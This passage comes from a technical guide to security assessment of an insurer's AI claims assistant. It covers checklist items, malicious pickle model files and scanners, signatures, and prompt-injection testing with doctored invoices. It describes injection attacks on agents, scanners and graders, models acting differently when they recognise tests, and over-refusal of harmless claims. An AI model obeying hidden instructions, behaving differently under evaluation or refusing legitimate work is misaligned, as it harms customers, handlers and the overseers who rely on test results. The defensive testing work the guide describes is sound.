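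Where several requirements address one threat, the checklist should show which are mandatory and which can substitute for one another. Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches by scoring five open-source AI projects on controls linked to 54 attack techniques in MITRE ATLAS. When they treated every linked control as mandatory, all five projects got the worst possible result on all 54 techniques, and none improved after the researchers raised a set of controls to full marks. When they allowed some controls to substitute for others, the same changes lowered the projects' total scores by 7% to 18% (lower is better). The results under the strict method were so poor partly because the researchers looked only at public repositories and counted anything they couldn't see as missing. An assessor with access to internal records would find more, but careful and careless teams could still get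 the same result if every item is mandatory.

### The parts of an item

Every item has eight parts. The example below adds an interval to the AISVS requirement on changing credentials.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | CON-02 |
| Wording | The connector's database account gets a new credential at least every 30 days |
| Tier | 2 and 3 |
| Evidence and where to find it | Settings and log of the secrets store; the assessor's own attempt to log in with the previous credential |
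| Pass condition | Automatic changes are on, the log has no gap over 30 days, and the previous credential fails |
| Owner | Head of the platform team |
| Source standard | OWASP AISVS, v1.0-C9.4.3 |
| Review date | 1 June 2027 |

The owner is the person who must fix a failure, and should never be the assessor. On the review date, someone checks whether the item's own wording, interval and source are still right.

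The evidence field deserves the most care, because assessors who look in different places will find different things. Huang and colleagues specified which files count as evidence for each of their controls. The assessor looks for pinned software versions in the lock files that record exact versions, and checks the integrity of a release by looking for checksum or signature files.

The insurer's form should also offer four results: met, not met, not applicable and not checked. At the gate, "not checked" can't count as a pass. Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) found a need for the last two results in *AgentStripes*, where they used language models as judges to rate 30 public agent projects on an eight-level scale. They could not settle a level for 12 of the projects because the judges hadn't seen the necessary files. They reported these as undetermined, which keeps readers from mistaking a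 missing file for a missing safeguard. An early version of their method also rated agents that take no consequential actions "adequate" at controlling such actions, and the next version will record "not applicable" instead.

Naik and colleagues also record the strength of the evidence separately from the rating. A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation gets the top rating but the weakest evidence grade, while independent testing gets the strongest evidence grade. The insurer can do this with one extra column that records whether the evidence is a document, a configuration file or a test on the running system.

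### Rewriting a vague item

Many checklists include some form of the item "The model is protected against prompt injection," which two assessors can read correctly and still mark differently. One ticks the box because a filter is installed, while another leaves it blank after getting an instruction past the filter in ten minutes. OWASP keeps such subjective wording out of AISVS.

For the claims assistant, the item could become five:

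- The software that builds the prompt puts uploaded text in a marked field, separate from the standing instructions. (Inspection of the code.)
- When the assessor uploads a fixed set of doctored invoices, the attack success rate stays at or below the limit for the tier. (Test.)
- The database refuses any request from the connector for a claim other than the one the handler has open. (Test.)
- The handler's screen loads no images from addresses that the model writes. (Test.)
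- The payment system rejects any payment that lacks a handler's approval. (Test.)

The first two items test whether the model resists the attack. The other three limit what the attacker gains if it fails, and they deserve more weight because ordinary software enforces them. An assessor can also record a clear failure on any of the five, which was impossible with the original.

### Core, modules and inherited controls

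The checklist has a common core for every component and separate modules for each component type, so that an assessor checking a price guide does not have to work through questions about agent permissions. The core covers the inventory entry, a named owner, change control, access rights, logging and a way to restore the previous version. The insurer needs modules for model files, hosted models, data and retrieval stores, prompt templates and guardrails, and agents and connectors. In addition to the core, the adapter needs the model-file and data modules, and the connector needs the agent module.

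A module should contain only what the core lacks. Under several controls, the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for application providers repeat the shared guidance for all providers almost word for word, so a reader has to compare the two to find the one line that differs.

Some requirements have the same answer for every component because the shared platform provides the control. If all staff log in through one system, the platform team can prove once a year that the system works, and each component can inherit the result. The platform team then needs its own assessment. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* cover this layer, including access management and monitoring.

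Inheritance saves a great deal of work, but it fails in several ways that are easy to miss on paper.

**The component bypasses the control.** The insurer's shared gateway might log every model request and strip account numbers from it. If the software that handles overload sends requests straight to the hosted provider, those requests go unlogged and keep their account numbers. The inventory would still list the gateway as part of the assistant, and ordinary tests would still pass because they rarely create enough load to trigger the fallback.

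**The control is available but off.** Naik and colleagues have a rule for this: a safeguard that a framework offers but the release does not enable can score at most 1 out of 3. (By mistake, the rule never reached the judges in their trial, so they have not tested it.)

A control can fail a requirement because it works at the wrong layer. OWASP explains in *C09 Orchestration and Agentic Action*, a pre-release draft of the AISVS chapter on agents, that a token cap at the gateway doesn't meet the requirement for limits on each agent task. The gateway can cap total spend, but it can't detect that a single task has called the same tool 400 times. The software that runs the agent has to enforce the limit.

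**The control checks a different identity from the one the database uses.** The login system verifies who the handler is, but if the connector then uses one database account for all handlers, the database can't tell which claims this handler may open.

A component should inherit a result only if the assessor has the platform's current result and proof that the component uses the control. The best proof is a failed attempt to bypass the control. For the fallback, the assessor sends a request directly from the assistant's server to the hosted provider, and the network should block it.

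### Why assessors disagree

Researchers have measured agreement between security assessors several times, and the results range from near-perfect to little better than chance. Much of the difference seems to come from the question the researchers asked.

Assessors agree most when the questions are narrow. In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), two people independently checked small programs for a fixed list of weaknesses and marked each as present or absent. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.962. Kappa is (observed − chance) / (1 − chance), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

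Assessors agree less when they use graded scales. In the study by Huang and colleagues, two assessors used a written rubric to score 15 controls on two AI projects from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60%). Given how often each assessor used each score, chance alone would produce about 32% agreement, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32), or 0.41. The two scores were within one level of each other in 96.7% of cases, which Huang and colleagues find reassuring. This is less reassuring for a gate, because one level can be the difference between a pass and a fail. With a pass mark of 2, the assessors would have reached opposite verdicts on five of the 30 items.

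The two assessors disagreed mostly where documentation described a control but no file proved it. In the largest disagreement, one assessor gave a project 0 for vulnerability scanning and the other gave it 2. A team can write that it scans its code without making a failed scan block a release, and the rubric did not specify whether the written statement was enough.

Assessors are least consistent when a checklist item depends on an unclear concept. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. An evaluator picks a value for each of eight metrics, and a formula calculates the score. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to rate common flaws. The Scope metric records whether a flaw in one component affects resources beyond that component's security boundary. For each of the five flaws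 on which the researchers analysed Scope, about 60% chose one answer and 40% the other.

People are also inconsistent in their own ratings. Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% changed the severity of at least one. Some people also choose their inputs to get the score they want. One participant admitted to choosing a "physical" attack vector for a flaw just to bring the score down to low.

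The evidence an assessor sees may affect the rating as much as who the assessor is. When Naik and colleagues had AI judges rate the same evidence twice, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same. When the selection of evidence changed, only 11 of 22 did. The judges were language models from one family, so the figures may not apply to people, but they are another reason to specify where each assessor should look for evidence.

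### Scoring guides with examples

For each item, a scoring guide gives one example of evidence that passes, one that fails, and a borderline case with a ruling. It also needs a rule for cases it doesn't cover. Huang and colleagues give ambiguous cases the lower score, which prevents a team from getting credit for a control it has only described.

Whether assessors agree depends heavily on how the scoring guide is worded. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a grading table with four written levels per row. In one row, the top two levels are nearly identical, except that the lower one adds that there is "some room for improvement". Two careful assessors could easily disagree about which level applies. Three of the six experts interviewed for the paper expected errors from causes that included inconsistent judgement between assessors. By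 contrast, the top two levels for vulnerability scanning in the rubric by Huang and colleagues are "scheduled" and "scheduled + blocked merges", which an assessor can tell apart by trying to merge code that fails the scan.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, reports the best result with examples. Eight raters from universities and industry worked through two practice examples and then rated the severity of 25 threats. Pairs of raters chose the same severity band 92.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 84.6% to 98.0%). That is far better than the CVSS results, but the insurer will probably see less agreement. The raters didn't have to find any evidence, and the figure isn't corrected for chance, so it would be high if most of the threats fell into one band. The study also had no comparison group without practice examples.

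Wunder and colleagues offer weaker but useful evidence on how to deliver the guide. Participants who used the official documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it. Neither years of CVSS experience nor the official training made a measurable difference, though so few participants had taken the training that the study was unlikely to detect a benefit. Since 77% used an online calculator, the researchers suggest improving the guidance there. The insurer should likewise put the examples in the form, next to each item, rather than in a separate manual. But examples don't make a confusing concept clear, since the CVSS documents include them for Scope and people still split 60 to 40 on it.

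Before using the checklist at the gate, the insurer can run a small trial. Two assessors score the same component independently, then compare their answers item by item. Where they differ, the drafter rewrites the item or adds the case to the guide. A second round on a different component will show whether the changes helped.

### A short list or a long one

Long checklists tire assessors, who then tick boxes without checking carefully. In a pilot for the CVSS study, 18 experienced evaluators rated ten flaws each, at about four minutes per flaw. Several felt drained afterwards, and the researchers cut the main survey to four flaws. The median CVSS rating takes five minutes. At that pace, the 191 requirements of AISVS would take about 16 hours per component, before any attack testing. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues also worried about time and cost. They suggested reserving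 the process for high-risk uses and asking people fewer questions about stages they know less well.

Short checklists leave gaps, though, that general good practice doesn't fill. When Huang and colleagues raised a set of common controls to full marks, all five projects improved overall, but each still had at least one attack technique at the highest level of feasibility because the specific controls against it were missing. They calculated this from their own scoring rules, without real attacks, but the reasoning is sound. A ten-item list on passwords, patches and logs would leave the claims assistant open to a doctored invoice.

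Tiers and modules ease the choice between a short list and a long one. A Tier 1 tool can go through with the core alone, perhaps a dozen items. The claims assistant needs the long list, but the platform team answers part of it once for everybody, and no single assessor has to answer all of it. If time is still short, the insurer should cut items not tied to a plausible attacker before any that cover the route from an upload to a payment. Finding out whether either kind of list reduces harm would require data on incidents.

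### A sample extract

The ten items below come from the claims assistant's checklist. All have a review date of 1 June 2027. The insurer chose the intervals and test counts itself.

| Item | Requirement | Tier | Evidence and where to find it | Pass condition | Owner | Threat; source standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-01 | The inventory lists the component's exact version and all its connections | 1–3 | Inventory row; live configuration on the server | The two match | Claims IT manager | LLM04:2026; ETSI EN 304 223 |
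| MOD-01 | Model and adapter files are the ones the supplier released | 1–3 | Supplier's published hashes; hashes the assessor computes on the server | Every hash matches | Platform team | LLM04:2026; AISVS v1.0, chapter 6 |
| DAT-01 | The store returns an upload only for the claim it belongs to | 2–3 | Log of 50 searches from one test claim for text planted in another | No planted text comes back | Data team | LLM02:2026; AISVS v1.0, chapter 8 |
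| PRM-01 | A second person approves every change to the prompt template | 2–3 | Change history in the code repository | Every change has an approver other than its writer | Claims IT manager | LLM01:2026; AISVS v1.0, chapter 3 |
| INJ-01 | The assistant resists instructions hidden in uploads | 2–3 | Attack test report with all prompts and outputs | Attack success rate at or below the tier's limit | Claims IT manager | LLM01:2026, ASI01; AISVS v1.0, chapter 2 |
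| CON-01 | The connector reaches only the claim the handler has open | 2–3 | Database log of 20 test requests for other claims | The database refuses all 20 | Platform team | LLM03:2026, ASI03; AISVS v1.0, chapter 10 |
| CON-02 | The connector's account gets a new credential at least every 30 days | 2–3 | Settings and log of the secrets store; login test | Automatic changes on, no gap over 30 days, old credential fails | Platform team | ASI03; AISVS v1.0-C9.4.3 |
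| CON-03 | No payment leaves without a handler's approval of that exact amount | 3 | Two test payments in a copy of the payment system | The system rejects one with no approval and one altered after approval | Payments manager | ASI02; AISVS v1.0, chapter 9 |
| OUT-01 | The handler's screen loads nothing from addresses the model writes | 2–3 | Browser's network log while the model outputs a test address | No request to the test address | Claims IT manager | LLM10:2026; AISVS v1.0, chapter 7 |
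| HOS-01 | All fallback requests pass through the shared gateway | 2–3 | Gateway log; provider's usage record; direct request from the assistant's server | The counts match and the direct request fails | Platform team | LLM02:2026; AISVS v1.0, chapter 4 |

The scoring guide for CON-01 might read as follows. The connector passes if the database log records 20 refusals under the connector's own account. It fails if the account can read every claim and only the model's standing instructions limit it to one, because an attacker who controls the model can bypass those instructions. In the borderline case, where the database blocks access to other claims but its search function still returns other claimants' names, the connector fails because a name linked to a claim is already customer data.

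## Checking model files and where they came from

The sample checklist has one item for model files, the hash comparison in MOD-01. A match rules out a swapped or damaged download, but the file could still be harmful if the supplier released it that way. The assessor also can't use MOD-01 on a file that a third party has compressed or converted, because the supplier never published a hash for that version. The checks below cover both cases.

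### Why loading a model can run code

A program saves a model by turning it into a stream of bytes and loads it by reversing the process. Pickle, Python's built-in format, stores a series of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and the loader carries them out one by one. Most of these instructions are routine, such as creating a list and filling it with numbers, but some import a function from software on the computer and call it with values from the file.

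Libraries need these calls to rebuild complicated models, but an attacker can use them to run operating-system commands with the permissions of whoever loads the file. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, that stole credentials or gave an outsider remote control of the machine.

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, holds only weight values, so the file contains no instructions for the loader to carry out. GGUF, a format for running compressed models on modest hardware, also restricts a file to predefined kinds of data. But the format alone doesn't make loading safe. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that a weights-only file needs program code from somewhere else, and that code needs checking too.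 The insurer should therefore take the code from a fixed version of an established library and refuse any Python files that come with the model.

Pickle is still common enough that an assessor will encounter it. In *DITTO* (October 2026), Qin, Li and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found 9,544 pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%). In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues had found pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories. The difference doesn't mean pickle use fell by that much, because Qin and colleagues counted only new repositories, while the earlier study included old ones. A well-known publisher doesn't guarantee a safer format, since OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM all had pickle files in the newer sample.

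### Scanners and their false alarms

A scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them. Most scanners compare the names of the functions in the file with lists of safe or dangerous ones. This produces false alarms because the same function can be used harmlessly or harmfully. For example, many image-recognition models in the YOLO family use a standard Python function to look up a part of the model by name. Scanners flag that function because an attacker could use it too.

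Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, on 706 models that they had inspected by hand and found harmless. It flagged 177 of them, or 25.1%. The rate for ordinary pickle files could be quite different, because 685 of the files in this sample had no valid scan result on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face had labelled the other 21 unsafe.

Their scanner, DITTO, examines how a file uses each function. It finds the pickle instructions through the same loading software the user would run, then simulates them with placeholders for the risky calls. It discards the routine steps and uses a language model to check whether the rest look like ordinary model loading. The researchers compared DITTO with three existing scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models.

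| Scanner | Files it managed to scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns cover only the files that each scanner managed to scan. ModelScan gave no result for about a fifth of the files, so its low false-alarm rate is less impressive than it looks. On the insurer's form, those files would count as "not checked", which can't pass the gate.

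The false-alarm rate matters so much because malicious files are rare. Suppose one pickle file in 1,000 is malicious and the scanner catches it. At a false-alarm rate of 25.1%, the scanner also flags about 251 of the 999 harmless files (999 × 0.251), which a reviewer then has to check. At 0.7%, it flags about 7.

Even with DITTO, seven out of eight alarms would be false. On the benchmark, where roughly one file in eleven was malicious, about 93% of its alarms were real. The one-in-1,000 figure is an assumption, and the true share among popular models from known publishers may well be lower, which would raise the proportion of false alarms.

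The insurer handles far fewer files. If it considers 20 pickle files a year, it can expect about five false alarms with PickleScan and one every seven years with DITTO. Five alarms are manageable if somebody has time to investigate them, but staff may get used to dismissing alarms and then dismiss a real one.

DITTO missed none of the 92 attacks, but that result is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%, even if the attacks are typical of real ones. The test also wasn't fully independent of DITTO's design, because about two-thirds of the benchmark came from the files the researchers had used to study the weaknesses of older scanners.

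The verdict also depends on the language model inside the scanner. When the researchers replaced the default model with GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. Across three runs with the default model, DITTO raised 20 false alarms. In 7 of them, the model's reasoning described the file as harmless but its verdict was "likely malicious". An attacker could also use prompt injection, putting text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO still caught the attack in a preliminary test, but the researchers accept that a more sophisticated attempt might work. An insurer that uses such a scanner should record which language model the scanner runs and test it again when that model changes.

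### Restricted loaders

A restricted loader runs only the functions on an approved list and rejects any file that calls another function. This protects better than a scan because a forbidden function doesn't run even if nobody has noticed it. However, some harmless models won't load.

PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, has had such a loader on by default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model used a function that PyTorch's loader forbids. Some libraries therefore turn the protection off in their own code, and a user who follows the library's instructions may not realise this, so the assessor should inspect the settings of the loader that actually runs.

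PickleBall, the loader that Kellas and colleagues built, analyses each library's source code to make a separate list of the functions its models legitimately need, and allows only those. In their test it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. It refused the other 51, of which 36 belonged to the YOLO family. A team that needs one of those 36 would be tempted to switch the loader off.

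The simplest policy for the insurer is to accept only safetensors and other approved data formats. If a model exists only as a pickle file, a technician can scan it, load it with a restricted loader on an isolated machine that holds no customer data, and save the weights as safetensors. Isolation matters because conversion involves loading the file. Only the converted copy should go to production servers.

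### What hashes, signatures and attestations prove

A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but not who made them. An attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the published hash. A signature makes this attack much harder because the publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature against the publisher's verified identity.

A model usually consists of several files, including weights, settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into units the model can process. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a single list of every file's hash. If someone replaces only the settings file, its hash will no longer match the list. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a common format for these signed lists, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS).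 NVIDIA has used it for every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

To verify a signature, the assessor first decides whose signature the insurer will accept. The assessor then checks that the signature belongs to that identity, recalculates the hash of each file, and compares the results with the signed list. The check is nearly useless without the first step, because an attacker can produce a valid signature with their own identity.

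A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless. The publisher may be malicious, or may have unknowingly signed a model with a backdoor. A signature also can't reveal changes made before signing, so CoSAI advises publishers to sign as soon as training ends and again at publication, which would expose tampering by an insider between those points.

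An attestation is a signed claim attached to the file. It may describe how the model was made, including the data and software used, or report a property such as a test score. A valid attestation shows who made the claim, but the assessor still has to decide whether to believe it. Some claims are easy to check. For example, if the contractor attests that it trained the adapter on a dataset with a particular hash, the insurer, which supplied the dataset, can compare that hash with the hash of its own copy.

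An AI bill of materials lists the models, data and software in a system in a machine-readable format such as CycloneDX ML-BOM. Anyone can leave an entry out, so the list alone is weak evidence of what the system contains. It is most useful when somebody reports a problem with a base model and the insurer needs to find every adapter and tool built on it.

| Record | What a valid one shows | What it leaves open |
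|---|---|---|
| Hash | Two files are identical | Who made the file |
| Signature | A known party released the file, and nobody has changed it since signing | Whether the file is harmless |
| Attestation | A known party made a claim about this exact file | Whether the claim is true |
| AI bill of materials | What its writer listed as parts of the system | Whether the list is complete |

Few developers seem to make such checks in their code. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged. They found that 3,757 of the models (22.1%) were each referenced in at least one open-source project. Starting from 1,156 Python files, they then looked for recurring patterns in the code around the models' names and found none that verified a model's origin.

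Both results probably overstate the danger. Scanners often raise false alarms, so many flagged models may be harmless. A company may also verify its models in a separate deployment system, and those checks wouldn't appear in this code. Still, Nguyen and colleagues give good reason to inspect how an application loads its model as well as scan the file.

### When the signed file isn't the one that runs

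Many organisations run a quantised model, which stores each weight with fewer bits, often about 4 instead of 16. The smaller file needs less memory, so it can run on cheaper hardware. A third party often makes this file from the developer's weights. The developer's signature covers only the original file, so it gives no direct assurance about the quantised one.

A signature from the third party would show who made the quantised file, but not that the conversion is faithful, because someone who had tampered with the weights could also sign the result. The surest check is to repeat the conversion from the original weights and compare the hashes.

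In October 2026, Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, reported how often publishers disclose enough for this. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and excluded two that had no model weights in that format. None of the remaining 198 recorded everything needed to reproduce its file exactly. In 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data were available, and the missing part was the record of the software build. (Calibration data are statistics that tell the conversion software which weights matter most.)

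The zero is partly due to the format, since GGUF has no field for the build, and some files can still be reproduced. The researchers tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that disclosed an unusual amount of information. Using only the models' description pages, they reproduced one. When they also used the number of bits for each part of the model and a compiler setting that affects rounding, they reproduced seven on one common type of processor and five on another.

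Rounding causes much of the difficulty in checking converted model files by their hashes. Two machines converting the same model can round a few numbers differently and produce files with different hashes, even when nobody has tampered with either file. One compiler setting removed these differences for the file types tested on both kinds of machine, with no measurable loss of quality.

Accepting small differences leaves room for an attacker, because only an exact match rules out small malicious edits to the weights. Liu and Tsai found that when their statistical tests had to allow for several honest builds, they could miss random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights. A small targeted edit also escaped all of their tests and changed the model's answers to two test prompts.

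An exact match does not prove that the file is safe, because a malicious developer can prepare original weights that misbehave only after conversion, even when the conversion is honest. The behaviour tests must therefore use the quantised file that will run in production.

The insurer can avoid most of this work by making the quantised file itself. It would download the signed original weights, convert them with a recorded version of the software, and sign the result with its own key. It also needs to keep the exact calibration file. When Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly, and using their version changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. With the saved calibration file, a colleague can repeat the conversion on another machine, and the hashes of the two quantised files should match.

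### Checking the file when the server loads it

A model can pass every security check and still change before it runs. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes how this can happen in KServe, an open-source platform for running models on Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers. Kubernetes can check the signature on a packaged program before starting it, but many companies keep their models as loose files in cloud storage, and KServe downloads those after the check. If someone has replaced the files in the meantime, the server loads the replacements.

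Kliukovkin proposes putting the expected hash in the deployment settings and having the component that downloads the model compare it. For a 140 GB model, calculating the hash during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time. Calculating it afterwards added 53%, because the server had to read the whole file from disk again. The test server's fairly slow disk hid the time spent hashing, so hashing during the download might add more delay with a faster disk.

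Hashing can take longer than loading when a server reads a model straight into its graphics processors. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash a model with 1.6 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Their system, which hashes the model on the graphics processor, was up to 269 times faster. The insurer rarely restarts its model server, so it can probably accept the slower method.

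A signature check at loading time should confirm that a trusted publisher signed the model and, as Kliukovkin does, also check the model's name and, where possible, its version. Otherwise, someone who controls the storage could substitute an old version that has a known weakness but still carries the publisher's valid signature. The server must also refuse to start if the signature is missing, because the same attacker could delete it. Only logging a warning can help during a transition, but it doesn't stop an attack.

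The KServe project was still reviewing the proposal when Kliukovkin described it. The proposal would not stop other software with access to the same storage area from altering the file after the check. The insurer can reduce this risk by making the area read-only and keeping other programs out of it.

### Allow, quarantine or block

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that combines most of these checks. The gate checks the file format, verifies any signatures and attestations, scans the files, and can use the results of a trial run in isolation. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the component and records why. Quarantine corresponds to "hold" in the insurer's process, with the file kept away from other systems. The same gate applies before training, fine-tuning and deployment, so a model may pass through it more than once.

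The design is sensible, but it comes from a short position paper that reports no experiment. Tan and colleagues plan to measure its coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one rule raises an alarm. They also plan to count false alarms on harmless files. The coverage figure will mean little without that count, because a gate that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

The insurer can add the checks to its model-file module. The wording below is the insurer's own, and the last column lists the matching chapter of OWASP's AISVS.

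| Item | Requirement | Pass condition | AISVS chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD-02 | The weights are in an approved data format, and the server runs no code from the model's repository | The file list contains no pickle or Python files, and the loader's settings forbid outside code | 6 |
| MOD-03 | An approved publisher has signed this model and version | The signature is valid and every file matches the signed list | 6 |
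| MOD-04 | The insurer can trace a quantised file to signed original weights | A second conversion gives the same hash | 3 and 6 |
| MOD-05 | The server checks the model each time it loads it | The server refuses a test copy with one changed byte and another with no signature | 3 |

Suppose the developer of the claims assistant's main model publishes signed weights in both safetensors and pickle. The assessor discards the pickle copies, verifies the signature on the rest, and runs the scans. All the checks pass, so the model passes the gate and enters the test environment, where the behaviour tests can begin. The decision about live use comes later.

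The claims IT team would rather use a 4-bit version posted by a volunteer, because it fits on the insurer's existing server. No signed record links this version to the developer's weights, so it fails MOD-04 and goes into quarantine. The assessor records what is missing and what is needed to release the file. The team could try to reproduce the volunteer's conversion, but making its own is probably quicker.

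The gate blocks a file when there is positive evidence of tampering or attack. It blocks a file whose hash differs from the developer's signed list if a fresh download gives the same result, because an accidental error is then unlikely. It also blocks a file that tries to contact an outside server during a trial load in isolation.

Many developers don't sign their models, so rejecting every unsigned model would exclude many useful ones. For an unsigned model, the assessor can compare the file's hash with one from the developer's official site and another obtained separately, for example by asking the developer. This is weaker evidence than a signature, so the insurer should record the unsigned model as an exception with an end date, and check whether the developer has started signing before renewing the exception.

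The contractor's adapter arrives as an unsigned pickle file, and PickleScan flags one of its functions. PickleScan often flags harmless files, so quarantine is a better first response than blocking. The assessor asks the contractor to explain the function, save the adapter again as safetensors, and sign it with an attestation that names the base model and the training data. A contractor who still has the original adapter should be able to do this within a day. If the contractor can't explain the function, the adapter stays in quarantine even after the conversion, because the insurer still doesn't know what happened on the machine that produced it.

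## Testing how a model behaves under attack

The claims assistant's main model has passed its file checks and now runs in a test environment with invented customers and a copy of the claims database. Those checks didn't test how the assistant responds when an invoice contains an instruction, so the assessor has to attack it many times, in ways that match its real use, and count how often the attacks work.

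OWASP's *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, a pre-release draft of an AISVS chapter, places safety evaluations with defined pass and fail thresholds at Level 1, the basic level. Level 2 adds security tests of agents, connectors, retrieval and guardrails on a versioned test harness, the software that feeds cases to the system and records what happens.

### Choosing the cases

The attack goals should come from how the system is used. Many public test sets consist of requests for forbidden content, such as instructions for making weapons, but a fraudulent claimant has no interest in those. Someone attacking the claims assistant would want to get a higher payment, see another customer's claim, send claim data outside the company, or put a false note in a record. They would also want the wording of the standing instructions, to help plan the next attempt.

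AgentDojo, a test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich, turns such goals into test cases by giving the agent a legitimate task and placing an instruction to do something harmful in the data it reads. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version for the UK government's testing software, measures both how well the agent does the legitimate task and how well it resists the attack. The insurer can build its cases the same way, with "summarise this claim and propose a payment" as the legitimate task.

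| Group of cases | What the cases contain | Whom or what they represent |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden injection | Invoices, letters and photographs with instructions in them | A dishonest customer |
| Direct injection | Instructions typed into the handler's question box | A dishonest handler, or a stolen account |
| Data extraction | Attempts to obtain the prompt, other customers' details or the adapter's training data | Anyone who can question the model |
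| Ordinary claims | Realistic claims with no attack | Daily work |
| Harmless lookalikes | Innocent text that resembles an attack | Honest customers with unlucky wording |

Testing whether training data can be extracted from the adapter requires a comparison group. The assessor gives the model the start of real claim records from the training data and checks whether it completes the rest. The model will sometimes correctly complete a common surname or a typical repair cost without having memorised the record, so the assessor repeats the test with claims that were not in the training data. Only a higher success rate on the training claims points to memorised records. For the next adapter, the contractor can add a few dozen invented claimants to the data before training. If the model later produces one of their made-up phone numbers, it almost certainly memorised it.

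The lookalikes test for over-refusal, where a system rejects harmless work. Honest customers write things like "please ignore my previous invoice, the garage made a mistake". An assistant that refuses every claim with wording like this would score perfectly on the attack cases but be useless to the handlers.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported this trade-off in Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. A pass rate alone can also hide differences in how models respond. In attack tests by the security vendor Reco, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had nearly identical safety scores, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8, which typically explained what looked suspicious. A claims handler needs that explanation because an empty response doesn't show that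 the customer may have attempted fraud.

### The test harness

Two test results are comparable only if the assessor knows what changed between them. The record for each run therefore includes the hashes of the model and adapter, the prompt template, the randomness setting, the tools, the test cases, the grader and the number of attempts. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) attributes misleading robustness tests to mismatched models, unverified attack code and uneven computing budgets. If the old version of the assistant faced 200 attempts per case and the new one faces 50, the new one will look safer even if it is equally vulnerable.

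Open-source tools cover part of this. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) provides twelve attack algorithms and datasets for testing harmfulness, over-refusal and usefulness, and it lets anyone reproduce a run exactly. Its grading software also works separately, so a team can keep the same grader while changing the attacks. The insurer would still have to write its own claims cases.

Bugs in the test harness can also distort results. For example, a bug that stops the assistant from opening the doctored invoice would produce an attack success rate of zero. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that CAISI staff spent several days improving AgentDojo and fixed various bugs in its default scenarios before using it. NIST has published the improved code as *AgentDojo-Inspect*. To check for such bugs, the assessor can run the same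 cases on a weakened copy of the assistant, for example one without the protective instructions. If no attack succeeds there either, the harness is probably broken.

The cases also have to look real, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the developer's published report on the model's tests. In 43% of the transcripts from automated behaviour audits, an analysis of the model's internal activity linked its recognition of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic hardly estimates how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The insurer can at least avoid customers called "Test Person" and invoices for round sums, and mix attacks among ordinary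 claims.

### How graders err

A grader decides whether each attack succeeded. For many of the insurer's cases, ordinary software can do this by checking whether the proposed payment in the test database matches the valid invoices. This is the best kind of grader because it checks what the assistant did rather than what it wrote about it. Free text is harder to grade because the grader has to read it, for example to notice that a summary mentions another customer's illness. With thousands of cases, that grader is usually a language model.

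Such a grader misses some successful attacks and flags some safe responses. It may miss a leak if the assistant gives the name in an unusual form, or mark a polite refusal as safe although the assistant had already written the false note. It may also raise a false alarm when the assistant quotes a hidden instruction in order to warn the handler. Because the grader reads the attacker's text, the injection may work on the grader too.

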